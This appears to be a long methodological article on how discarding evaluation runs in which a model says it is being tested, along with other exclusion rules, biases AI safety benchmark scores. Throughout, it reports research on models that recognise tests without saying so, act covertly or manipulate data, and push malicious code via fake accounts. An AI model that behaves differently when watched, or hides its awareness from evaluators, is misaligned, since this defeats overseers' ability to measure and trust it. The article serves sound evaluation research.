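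Discarding only the runs in which the model says it is being tested is much like keeping only the trials that people rated "no experience", so the same objections apply.

### How evaluators measure awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This awareness is stated if the model mentions it unprompted, in its answer or written reasoning, and unstated if the model doesn't mention it.

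Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured models' awareness of being tested in two ways for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They measured stated awareness by having a judge model scan transcripts for mentions of testing and people review the ones it flagged. They also tested whether models could recognise evaluations when asked. They either asked a model after a run whether it had been in an evaluation, or showed it two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from one.

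A third method uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reused 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations between the two gives a direction, called a linear probe, and a new prompt's position along that direction is its awareness score.

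Probe scores often disagree with a model's statements that it is being tested. In all six open models that Heidari and colleagues tested, the best probe scored a random test prompt above a random ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time. Yet at most 6.1% of any model's answers to an honesty test contained any stated awareness, and the correlation between probe scores and statements stayed below 0.19. The correlation was low partly because statements were so rare. Even in the model that made the most, a perfect probe could have reached a correlation of only about 0.41.

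Measures of evaluation awareness can also move in opposite directions between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites AISI results for two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who only scanned the transcripts for such mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

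Asking the model directly whether it is being tested has the opposite weakness, since the question can prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have during the run. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats stated awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness and recognition when asked as probably closer to an upper bound.

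### A thousand runs

Suppose evaluators run a model 1,000 times and it recognises the test in half of the runs. It misbehaves in 2% of the aware runs and 20% of the unaware ones, for a total of 110, or 11%. In 60% of the aware runs, the model says that it is being tested, and the evaluators discard those 300 runs. The remaining 700 include 200 aware runs in which the model didn't mention the test, 4 of them with misbehaviour, and 500 unaware runs, 100 of them with misbehaviour. The misbehaviour rate is now 104/700, or 14.9%, and 29% of the remaining runs are still aware.

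In general, let a be the share of runs that are aware, s the share of those in which the model says so, and m₁ and m₀ the misbehaviour rates with and without awareness. If awareness affects behaviour but stating it makes no further difference, the rate after discarding is

[a(1 − s)m₁ + (1 − a)m₀] / (1 − as).

| Aware runs in which the model says so | Runs left | Still aware | Misbehaviour rate |
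|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 50% | 11.0% |
| 10% | 950 | 47% | 11.5% |
| 60% | 700 | 29% | 14.9% |
| 90% | 550 | 9% | 18.4% |
| 100% | 500 | 0% | 20.0% |

In this example, discarding runs brings the estimate closer to 20%, but how close depends on s, which evaluators usually don't know. If a new version of the model recognises tests equally often and behaves in the same way, but says it is being tested in only 10% of aware runs, its filtered rate falls from 14.9% to 11.5%. It looks safer only because it states its awareness less often. A model that states its awareness more often can look less safe for the same reason. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more stated awareness than in earlier models, so the same rule would discard more of that model's runs.

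A large share of a model's awareness of being tested can go unstated. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal activations alone suggested awareness in 6.5% of conversation turns, while the model stated it in 0.8%. Another 9.4% were unclear. Discarding only the turns with a statement would leave about 89% of the turns in which Anthropic detected awareness.

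Even the 20% may not be the rate in real use, because a model can suspect a test when there isn't one. Souly and colleagues point out that a task that itself makes a model suspicious will probably do so outside a test too. If the model in the example suspected a test in 10% of real conversations, its misbehaviour rate there would be 18.2%.

### Why silent runs can still be aware

Shanks's objection about noisy awareness scores applies here. If a model recognises a scenario as a test every time but happens to say so in only 60% of runs, it is just as aware in the other 40%. If those runs were repeated, the model would mention the test in about 60% of them. Discarding every run with a mention would also remove some in which the model believed the scenario. Souly and colleagues counted any mention of a possible test, and found that models often went on to do the task and later reasoned as if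 the situation were real.

Some automated tests make this selection while they run. Souly and colleagues used Petri, in which one AI model simulates the users and software that the tested model interacts with. If the tested model shows awareness or refuses, the simulator can return to an earlier point and try a different branch. A model that always recognises the test and says so 60% of the time has a 92% chance of not saying so in at least one of five independent branches. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may only be finding branches where it doesn't detect awareness, though they expect this effect to be minor with current models. They separately report the result on the last branch, the average over all branches, and whether a behaviour occurred on any branch.

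Schmidt's objection also applies to a model's silence, which, like a low visibility rating, shows only that the model did not reach its threshold for mentioning a test. A model that writes little has fewer chances to mention one. It may also do so in reasoning that the evaluators can't see. Souly and colleagues found no stated awareness in GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning traces. *Propensity Inference* (2026) limits its analysis of stated awareness to models whose reasoning the researchers could consistently read.

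A model's reasoning can stay below the threshold throughout training. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), a judge scored a model's reasoning from 0 for no awareness to 2 for an explicit statement that the situation was a test. The score was 0 at almost every stage of training. But when asked directly, the untrained model called nearly every situation an evaluation. Early training made it do so much less often, and later training made it do so more often again.

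Two studies used models trained to show awareness visibly without stating it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to write Python type hints more often during tests. Type hints are optional notes about the kind of data a function handles. They regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable statement of awareness. The models still wrote type hints more often in tests than in ordinary use, by 7.0 percentage points in the main model and 65.3 in a smaller replication. A filter based on statements would have kept these runs as unaware, although the models were still behaving as they had been trained to in tests.

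Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and then trained it not to mention tests in its reasoning. On MMLU, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers, but a judge found the model recognising a test question in only 17.0% of its reasoning traces. If those runs were discarded, nearly every remaining answer would still carry the symbol. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary models, since this one was trained not to mention tests, and MMLU questions are easy to recognise as test questions.

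### When awareness depends on the task or the plan

People in experiments usually rate their awareness of a stimulus that the experimenter chose. With a model, the task or what the model is planning to do can make it aware, partway through a run, that it is being tested. Discarding those runs can then change which tasks and behaviours remain, even if awareness has no effect on what the model does.

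Suppose two scenarios are run 500 times each. The first is an obvious test, and the model says so in 80% of runs and misbehaves in 1%. The second is more believable, so the model mentions a test in only 10% of runs and misbehaves in 20%. Within each scenario, the misbehaviour rate is the same whether or not the model mentions a test. Over all 1,000 runs, the rate is 10.5%. Discarding the runs that mention a test leaves 100 from the first scenario and 450 from the second, which raises the rate to 16.5%. An evaluator could easily mistake this increase for evidence that the model behaves better when it knows it is being tested.

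*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned that it was facing a test of its alignment or ethics in 14.4% of all runs, but in only 7.2% of the runs in which it acted covertly. The correlation across 3,110 runs was weak but statistically significant, at −0.051. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had initially taken a negative correlation as a sign that GPT-5 behaved well because it was aware of being tested. It changed its conclusion after finding that differences between scenarios explained the correlation. Within most scenarios, awareness and covert action had no significant relationship.

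In one scenario, covert action was more common in the aware runs (correlation 0.271). GPT-5 tended to reason much more deeply about the ethical conflict in runs where it acted covertly, which probably gave it more chances to mention a test. In that scenario, discarding aware runs would remove a disproportionate share of the covert actions and make the model look safer.

The definition of awareness matters just as much, because two reasonable definitions would move the result in opposite directions when applied to the same runs. GPT-5 recognised an alignment test in 14.4% of all runs and 7.2% of those with covert actions. Discarding every run in which it did so would multiply its rate of covert action by (1 − 0.072)/(1 − 0.144), or 1.08, so a rate of 5% would become 5.4%. Apollo also recorded a broader kind of awareness, in which the model reasoned about the purpose of the environment and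 what behaviour it would reward. This appeared in 48.0% of all runs and 72.4% of those with covert actions. Discarding every run with this broader awareness would multiply the rate by 0.53, so 5% would become 2.7%.

### What the model thinks the test is for

Awareness doesn't always make a model behave better, although the thousand-run example assumes it does. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that, across three sets of scenarios, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in runs where it clearly reasoned that the situation was artificial as it did overall. It behaved better than average when it thought it was facing a safety test or a trap, and worse when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a simulation. In one run, Gemini called the situation "a classic AI ethics test" but still manipulated the data, admiring what it took to be a clever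 puzzle.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar split for Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its abilities, such as following instructions, than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. Discarding all aware runs removes both kinds, so the effect on the score depends on how many of each there are. For this reason, Google DeepMind warns that tests of artificial scenarios often don't give even an upper or lower bound on misbehaviour in real use.

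Neither comparison proves that a model's beliefs about a test caused its behaviour. A scenario that looks like a puzzle may offer easier ways to cheat, or a model might decide to break the rules and then call the scenario a puzzle as an excuse. Google DeepMind thinks such excuses are unlikely, since evaluators mostly judge models by their actions, but it accepts that it has no direct causal evidence.

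### Changing awareness by experiment

In an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a real developer and set up fake accounts to add to the pressure. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic later disagreed about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Sorting runs by what the models said can't settle this, because runs in which a model says it is being tested may differ from the rest in other ways. Researchers can learn more by changing how likely a model is to recognise a test and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

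Making the scenario more realistic is one way to reduce how often a model says it is being tested. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, then tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. On ordinary coding tasks, the most successful model could tell simulated sessions from real ones only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were still recognisable, partly because the tasks were unusually sensitive. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned possible testing in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5.

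The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, so discarding runs in which a model said it was being tested could not have changed the rate. Awareness of being tested may still have prevented sabotage in every run. UK AISI later found no spontaneous sabotage by Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 either, but said it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the tests.

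Ahlqvist and colleagues got models to misbehave more often, so they could compare behaviour at different levels of realism. In their version of Petri, the simulating model drafts several next steps, revises them using feedback from a copy of the tested model, and continues with the most believable one. To measure realism, they asked the tested model which of two transcripts, one simulated and one real, was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the simulated one 50% of the time.

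| Tested model | Simulated transcript chosen, before | After | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Stated awareness fell in all four models, though less clearly in GPT-5.5, which had little to begin with. If awareness had been suppressing misbehaviour, misbehaviour should have become more common, and it did in three of the models. But the more realistic scenarios also gave the models different tasks. They were longer and more gradual, and often strayed from the original instructions. Sonnet 4.6 refused obviously harmful requests in the original scenarios but went along with harm hidden in routine work in the new ones. GPT-5.5's bad scores had come mostly from drastic actions that nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator, which the new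 scenarios no longer provoked. The results therefore combine the effect of lower awareness with the effect of different tasks.

Editing the model's reasoning leaves the task unchanged. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described an experiment in which removing statements of awareness from a model's reasoning increased its covert behaviour and inserting them reduced it. Donnelly and colleagues cite another study in which the same kind of edit had little or no effect on open models' answers. Removing a statement may also leave the model aware that it is being tested, as the type-hint experiment showed.

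Researchers can also change a model's activations directly, which is called steering. Hua et al., in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write type hints when it was being tested, then used steering to make it behave during a test as it would in ordinary use. They knew what its ordinary behaviour was because they had trained the difference into the model.

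Results are harder to interpret when nobody knows how the model would behave in ordinary use. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying it was being tested made it more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. In Opus 4.6, reducing awareness of being tested modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, according to the system card excerpts in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than in tests, or that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere. If the second explanation is right, steering weakens a safeguard that would also work in real use, so the steered model looks worse than the one people use.

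### Re-running the model and reading its activations

Unlike psychologists, evaluators of AI models can restart their subject partway through a run. If they restart a model several times from just before it mentions a test, every continuation shares the same task and earlier conversation, and they can compare the continuations that mention the test with those that don't. Any difference in behaviour between the two groups can't come from the choice of scenario, though in both groups the model may have recognised the test before the restart.

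Aranguri's *logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* uses the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words to measure how close it is to saying it is being tested. This gives a score even for runs in which the model never says so, but it may work poorly for a model that recognises tests and has no tendency to mention them.

A model's activations may show that it is aware of being tested even when it never comes close to saying so. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for research on the inner workings of models, describes a tool that translates activations into text. The tool finds signs of awareness more often in test transcripts than in real conversations, and less often after researchers rewrite the tests to be more realistic. But researchers can't observe what a model believes, so they can't check whether any individual reading is correct.

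Donnelly and colleagues built their model to provide such a check, using the § symbol to label each run. They tried ten probes, 22 measures based on a method that translates activations into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None reliably predicted when the symbol would appear, even though the model mostly relied on obvious cues. For now, filtering runs by the model's activations instead of its statements would therefore replace one noisy measure with another.

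Outside evaluators often can't use these methods. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need more access to models' internals because of evaluation awareness. They may not even have a model's full written reasoning. Google DeepMind could sort Gemini's runs by awareness because it had the model's full reasoning. It did not sort the runs of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 because it had only summaries of their reasoning.

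## Which sampling assumptions fail, and what can be done about each

Evaluators sometimes have to leave data out. Psychologists have developed ways to correct for the resulting bias afterwards, and benchmark designers can avoid much of it through how they choose items. Both remedies depend on assumptions about where the items, runs and models came from, and some of those assumptions hold much better than others.

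### Items are a random draw from a stated population

An average score over 1,000 prompts describes those prompts. Anyone who uses its error bars to draw conclusions about a wider population, such as all the harmful requests that users send, is assuming that the evaluators drew the prompts at random from that population.

Psychologists rarely sample at random either, since they mostly test volunteers. Schmidt and colleagues add that people differ in kind as well as degree. One person may be guessing at hidden shapes while another identifies nearly all of them, and a change in timing can help one person and hinder another. A new group of volunteers can therefore give a different average, and a different share of them may see the shapes too well and have to be excluded.

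Most benchmark designers write their items or collect what they can find. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, used 150 items from a public test of whether models call software functions correctly, and do not claim these are "an independent sample from a stable population". Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, came closer to random sampling. They compared three versions of GPT on 900 items: 500 knowledge questions and 100 mathematics problems drawn at random from larger pools, and all 300 prompts of an instruction-following test. Their results describe those pools but not benchmarks in general, because they chose the three benchmarks for having many items that models pass on some runs and fail on others.

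Excluding items changes the population. If reviewers check every item for ambiguity without seeing any results, the items they keep are still a random draw, but from the narrower population of unambiguous requests, which the team can name when it reports the score. If reviewers check only the items that the model failed, the team can't name such a population, because ambiguous requests that the model passed stay in the test.

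Fixing the rules and the list of items in advance prevents this, provided the rules don't depend on the results. Chen and colleagues froze their list by recording its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They also decided beforehand to drop an item from every run if a technical fault made it impossible to score in one, so that all comparisons would cover the same items. They ended up dropping no items.

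Teams that can't afford to run a full benchmark have to choose a subset. They can safely use past results to do this if they keep passes and failures in the right proportions. Take the earlier example of 1,000 items with an average unsafe rate of 10%, in which the model failed 100 items on its first run. Those 100 had an average true rate of 18.2%, and the other 900 had one of 9.1%. Suppose the team picks 10 of the failed items and 90 of the passed ones at random and runs them again. The expected failure rate is

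0.1 × 18.2% + 0.9 × 9.1% = 10%,

which is correct, because the unlucky failures and the lucky passes cancel out. The same subset gives an unbiased score for any other model too, since both groups of items appear in their true proportions.

In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a version of this for programming agents. They group tasks by whether the agent solved them in a recent full run, and keep the same proportions in the subset. Within each group, they pick the tasks on which the agent's recorded steps were most typical of the group. Before picking, they delete phrases such as "tests passed" from the records because these give away the result. They use only earlier runs to choose tasks for later ones.

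A subset of typical tasks, a tenth the size of the full benchmark, cost about a tenth as much to run, and the median gap between its solve rate and the full benchmark's was below 5%. The best method that picked tasks at random was less dependable, with a largest error on any run of 14% for a typical draw of tasks and 35% for the unluckiest draw. But choosing typical tasks isn't random sampling, so the calculation above no longer guarantees an unbiased score. The evidence that the method works comes from the 58 past runs on which Ayyad and colleagues tested it.

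### Selection and scoring have independent errors

Shanks illustrates the second assumption with the heights of men in England, which average about 175 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Suppose someone measures every man with an error of about 3 cm and picks the quarter with the tallest measurements. These men's measured heights average 188.3 cm, but their true heights average 187.2 cm. The estimate is too high because it uses the same measurements that were used to pick the men. A second measurement of the same men would have given the right average.

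Experiments on unconscious perception have this problem when researchers use the same test to select unaware people and to show that they were unaware. They usually measure the effect of the hidden stimulus with a different task, whose errors may be independent of the test's. But the errors may be related if people do both tasks on the same trial. Schmidt and colleagues point out that many of the random changes that affect how well people see a stimulus should also affect their other responses to it.

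In benchmarks, the assumption fails when evaluators use the same answers to select items and score models. This is how a panel member's own vote lowers its score.

Shanks's main remedy is to split the data. Researchers can use the odd-numbered trials of an awareness test to choose the unaware people, then check whether those people still score at chance on the even-numbered trials and still show the effect.

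Evaluators can split runs in the same way. Suppose they run each of the 1,000 items ten times. If the true failure rates follow the Beta(1, 9) distribution, about 643 items will show no failures in the first five runs. Evaluators who called those items safe and used the same five runs to measure their failure rate would report 0%. In the other five runs, the items would fail about 6.7% of the time, which is two thirds of the average for the whole benchmark. To use all the data, evaluators can swap the two sets of runs, repeat the procedure and average the results.

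Xu and Wu split their data when choosing benchmarks. They ran 30 random items from each of 11 candidates ten times on each model, and used these results only to decide which benchmarks to include. Luck in the trial runs therefore couldn't affect the scores they reported.

New runs don't remove errors that recur. If a judge model always misclassifies a certain kind of polite refusal as compliance, it will do so both on the runs used to select items and on the runs used to score them. To make those errors independent, evaluators need a different judge model, or people, to grade the scoring runs.

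Yaron and colleagues found another limit of the split method when they simulated consciousness experiments. Under some conditions, it produced false evidence of an unconscious effect in up to 75.6% of experiments that had none. Splitting the data gives an unbiased estimate of the group's awareness, but researchers still have to show that this awareness is zero, and a short test can't distinguish zero from slightly more than zero. The error rate was highest in simulations where slight awareness was enough to produce a clear effect. Evaluators have the same problem if they want to claim that a model never fails the selected items, but not if they only want to know its failure rate on those items.

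### Correcting scores without a second measurement

If researchers have only one set of scores, they can try to estimate how much of each score is error. Malejka, Vadillo and colleagues, in *A simple formula for Bayesian shrinkage to correct regression to the mean*, warn that ignoring measurement error can lead to false-positive rates of up to 100%. Their correction, called shrinkage, moves each person's score toward the average of the group:

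corrected score = w × observed score + (1 − w) × group average.

The weight w is between 0 and 1. Malejka and colleagues compare several ways to set it. The simplest is to use the test's reliability. With that weight, averaging a subgroup's corrected scores gives the formula from Rothkirch and colleagues.

Suppose a model fails a benchmark item in all four of its runs, and the average failure rate across items is 10%. If the items' true failure rates follow a Beta(1, 9) distribution, the reliability of four runs is 4/14, or 0.29, and the corrected failure rate for that item is 36%. If most items instead have true rates near 0% and a few near 100%, as under Beta(0.1, 0.9), the reliability is 0.8 and the corrected rate is 82%. To know which figure is right, evaluators have to run enough items more than once to estimate the reliability.

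Evaluators who adjust item scores toward a group average also have to choose the right group. If a model fails copyright requests far more often than other requests, moving those items toward the average for the whole benchmark would make the model look safer on them than it is. Malejka and colleagues suggest using information about group membership, which for a benchmark could mean using the average for each category of request.

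Yaron and colleagues' method uses resampling instead of a formula to estimate how large an effect could arise just from misclassifying aware people as unaware. It then checks whether the observed effect is larger.

Suppose an awareness test has 100 two-choice trials. Someone who is guessing scores above 60% less than 2.5% of the time, so the researchers initially count everyone at or below 60% as unaware. If all of those people were guessing, about as many of them would score below 50% as above it. Say that 24 people score from 50% to 60%, but only 20 score from 40% up to 50%. The difference suggests that some of the 24 are aware, so the researchers lower the threshold by

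[(24/20)² − 1] × 2/√(4 × 100) = 0.044,

which brings it to 55.6%.

The researchers now treat everyone at or below 55.6% as truly unaware and randomly shuffle the experimental condition labels on their trials, which removes any real effect in that group. People above 55.6% keep their effects. The researchers then simulate a new awareness score for each person, based on their original accuracy and number of trials, and apply the original 60% threshold. Some aware people fall below it by chance and bring their effects into the "unaware" group. After repeating this 1,000 times, the researchers conclude that there is an unconscious effect only if the observed effect is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

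In the simulations, the false-positive rate never clearly exceeded 5%. When all 165 simulated people were unaware and the awareness test had 200 trials, the method detected a small unconscious effect about 70% of the time. It detected the effect less often when the test was shorter or more people were aware. Yaron and colleagues accept that the false-positive rate could exceed 5% if people who are barely aware show a very strong effect.

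Xu and Wu apply the same general idea to a benchmark. For each item, they have 50 results from one model version and 50 from another. They randomly split the 100 results into two new sets of 50, rerun their whole analysis, and repeat this 1,000 times. Since the two sets differ only by chance, any item that seems to have changed is a false alarm. At least 95% of the repetitions produced no false alarms. Evaluators could test an exclusion rule this way by simulating two models with the same true rates, applying the rule, and measuring how far apart the scores are.

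Another approach uses Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Researchers often require a value of at least 3. In the method that Dienes helped to develop, researchers count people as unaware only if the data clearly favour that conclusion, and leave out people whose data don't clearly favour either conclusion. With a test of fixed length, a stricter cutoff can also select people whose scores are low by luck, so it doesn't always reduce regression to the mean.

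Yaron and colleagues found that this method also produced few false positives, but it detected the small unconscious effect only 18% to 19% of the time, compared with about 70% for their own method under the same conditions. In 15 of the 19 real data sets they analysed, this method classified at most one person as unaware.

The approach may work better for benchmarks, because evaluators can keep adding runs. Suppose they want to know whether a model's failure rate on an item is 1% or 30%. After two runs without a failure, the Bayes factor in favour of 1% is 0.99²/0.70², or 2.0, which is below the cutoff. After four runs without a failure, it is 4.0, so they can count the item as one the model handles safely.

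Dienes argues in *When does selecting out conscious trials create regression to the mean?* that selecting trials by people's reports is often harmless. Researchers can calculate how large an effect regression to the mean could produce in their experiment, and that effect may be too small to matter. If it isn't, they can use a Bayes factor to compare the observed effect with a range of small effects instead of with exactly zero. Similarly, if an evaluator calculates that misclassified runs could explain at most half a point of the difference between two models, they could test whether the difference is larger than half a point.

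Schmidt and colleagues object that most corrections for regression to the mean need relatively strong assumptions. For example, a correction Dienes proposed in 2024 assumes that people are either conscious or unconscious of a stimulus with nothing in between, that they have no bias toward reporting one or the other, and that misclassification rates follow a particular probability distribution. Schmidt and colleagues contrast this with the method from Yaron's team, which avoids such a model. However, that method does assume that errors are independent across trials when it draws new awareness scores.

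Schmidt and colleagues would rather avoid such corrections by varying visibility experimentally and using every trial. Evaluators could similarly write requests at several levels of ambiguity and compare the levels using all the runs, instead of sorting requests afterwards by how the model responded.

### Repeated runs bring fresh noise

Splitting the data works only if random error in the second set of runs is independent of random error in the first. This assumption can fail because a language model may give exactly the same answer again, even though, unlike a person, it has no memory of earlier runs.

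Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens by running their 150 items ten times on each of three models at temperature 0. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of items changed between pass and fail at least once. They then made small changes to the prompts, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. Each model's overall accuracy stayed within about two percentage points, but some items switched from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. They report that changing the prompt caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning the same prompt.

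| Model | Items that ever changed in ten runs | Variation from prompt changes relative to re-runs, as reported | The same ratio, measured per item in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 150 | 58 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 150 | 11 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 of 150 | 16 | 1.7 |

The reported ratios are misleading because they compare the variation in individual items after a prompt change with the variation in the average score after a re-run. An average over 150 items varies much less than a single item. The last column uses figures from the paper's appendix to compare individual items in both cases. Prompt changes still mattered more for two of the three models, but by much less than the reported ratios suggest. The re-run estimates are rough, since only eight results in the whole experiment changed.

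Rerunning a nearly deterministic model can hide the effect of selection. The 8-billion-parameter Llama failed about 43 of the 150 items. If evaluators reran those items, on average about 0.2% would pass, and the evaluators might conclude that luck had played no part in choosing them. With a slightly different prompt, about 5% would pass. For Gemini, the figures are about 3% and 9%.

Those prompt changes were trivial, and larger ones can reveal that more of a result was due to luck. Re-running a deterministic model on the original prompts would have missed the disagreements Schröder found between retrained models and the points Li's panel members regained on reworded tasks.

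Whether this matters depends on what the evaluators want to claim. If a model always fails one exact prompt, that failure is real and will happen again. But if the prompt represents a kind of request, its wording is partly a matter of chance, so evaluators need several wordings of each request and should score the model on wordings they didn't use to select the request.

Other models vary much more between runs. The GPT versions that Xu and Wu tested don't let users set the temperature. In trial runs, they counted the items that at least one of the three models passed between 10% and 90% of the time. These made up 7% of the items from MMLU-Pro, 27% from GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) and 70% from the hard mathematics benchmark. Repeating runs with the same models would therefore reveal far more on the mathematics benchmark than on MMLU-Pro.

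Xu and Wu also checked what an evaluator would conclude from a single run of each model. They compared three pairs of GPT versions on all 900 items, for 2,700 comparisons. In 175 of these, the older version passed its single run and the newer one failed. The full set of 50 runs confirmed a reliable decline in only 87 of the 175. In 26 cases the two versions were practically equivalent, in 54 the evidence was inconclusive, and in 8 the newer version was better. In a test built from these 175 apparent declines, about half the items would be ones on which the newer model had not clearly become worse.

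### The tested models are unrelated to the models that filtered the items

When psychologists adjust a stimulus on one group of people and test it on another, the first group's lucky guesses don't predict the second group's. Two language models often have more in common than two groups of people do, such as training data or an earlier version they both came from. Xu and Wu found that two GPT versions had practically equivalent pass rates on 54% to 80% of items and reliably different ones on 12% to 24%, depending on the versions and the benchmark. The first range overstates how many specific weaknesses the versions share, because it includes items that are easy or hard for nearly every model.

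Equally safe models can look different if one is more correlated with the filtering model. In the earlier example, where the items were ones the filtering model had failed, a model with a correlation of 0.5 with the filtering model's true rates has an expected failure rate of 14.1%, and one with a correlation of 0.1 has an expected rate of 10.8%, even if both fail 10% of the full benchmark.

Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by selecting items with some developers' models and comparing only models from other developers. This works to the extent that models from different developers have different weaknesses. Any remaining bias may be small if a panel of models did the filtering, since Li found that even relatives of the voting models lost less than a point. Filtering with a single model is riskier.

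Another option is to choose a separate set of items for each developer, using only results from other developers' models. No model's results then affect which items it is tested on, but models from different developers get different items, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Choosing items using only past runs also prevents a new model's results from affecting its own test, though its predecessors' results may still have an effect.

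Keeping past passes and failures in their original proportions doesn't require the models to be independent. A team can therefore avoid the independence problem if it only wants a benchmark that is cheaper to run, but not if it wants a harder one, because then it has to keep proportionally more of the failures.

### Dropped data are missing for reasons unrelated to the result

Dropping some runs leaves a model's expected failure rate unchanged only if the model would have failed as often on the dropped runs as on the rest. Experimenters who exclude aware participants don't expect the equivalent assumption to hold, because they exclude those people for being different. For timeouts and unreadable answers, the assumption is false in many cases, though evaluators often hope it holds.

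In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama produced a malformed function call in 130 of its 1,500 runs, and Gemini did so in two. The researchers counted these runs as failures, and Llama's 130 made up 30% of its failures. Dropping the malformed runs as technical faults would have raised Llama's pass rate from about 71% to 78% and reduced Gemini's lead from more than 8 percentage points to less than 2.

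Evaluators can show how much such a decision matters by reporting the result under each treatment, as METR did with cheating. Xu and Wu scored instruction-following answers both strictly and loosely. Some answers failed the strict check but passed the loose one because only their surface formatting was wrong, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave more of these than GPT-5.5 did.

| Answers that passed only the loose check | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
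|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| Discard | 68.1% | 66.8% |
| Count as passes | 69.8% | 69.8% |

Xu and Wu published the first and last rows, and the middle row can be calculated from their counts. Sol is clearly worse when the program reading the answers can't handle small formatting errors, but the two models are level when it can. Someone who saw only the middle row would probably conclude that Sol was slightly worse at following instructions, and would miss that the whole difference came from formatting.

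If nobody knows how the dropped runs would have turned out, evaluators can still calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose they drop 100 of 1,000 runs and find 45 unsafe answers among the other 900. They would normally report an unsafe rate of 45/900, or 5%. If all 100 dropped runs were safe, the rate over all the runs would be 45/1,000, or 4.5%. If all 100 were unsafe, it would be 145/1,000, or 14.5%. In general, if evaluators drop a share d of the runs and the unsafe rate among the rest is r, the overall rate is between

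(1 − d)·r and (1 − d)·r + d.

The gap between the two limits is always d, the share of runs dropped. Adding more runs doesn't narrow it if the evaluators keep dropping the same share. These limits account only for the uncertainty from the missing results, so the evaluators still need ordinary error bars for the randomness in the runs they kept.

The 5% in the example is close to the lower limit because the kept runs were mostly safe. When failures are rare, the true rate can therefore be much higher than the measured rate but only slightly lower. If a developer has promised to keep the rate below 6%, 15 unsafe answers among the 100 dropped runs would be enough to break that promise. The evaluators can then consider whether the dropped runs could plausibly be unsafe three times as often as the kept runs. That might be unlikely after a network fault, but quite possible if the model produced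 gibberish or ran out of time on difficult requests.

The same calculation shows whether the dropped runs could reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a second model has a reported unsafe rate of 8%, and the evaluators also dropped a tenth of its runs. Its true rate is between 7.2% and 17.2%. This overlaps with the first model's range of 4.5% to 14.5%, so either model could be safer. If the evaluators had dropped only 1% of each model's runs, the ranges would be about 5.0% to 6.0% and 7.9% to 8.9%, so the dropped runs could not reverse the order.

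Worst-case limits are often too wide to be useful, but checking some of the dropped runs can narrow them. Suppose reviewers read 20 of the 100 dropped transcripts, chosen at random, and judge two of them unsafe. That suggests about ten unsafe answers among all 100, for an overall rate of 5.5%. Allowing for sampling error, the rate is probably between 4.7% and 7.7%, compared with the worst-case range of 4.5% to 14.5%. If the runs crashed before the model answered, evaluators can instead repeat a random sample of them, as long as they count the new results whatever they are.
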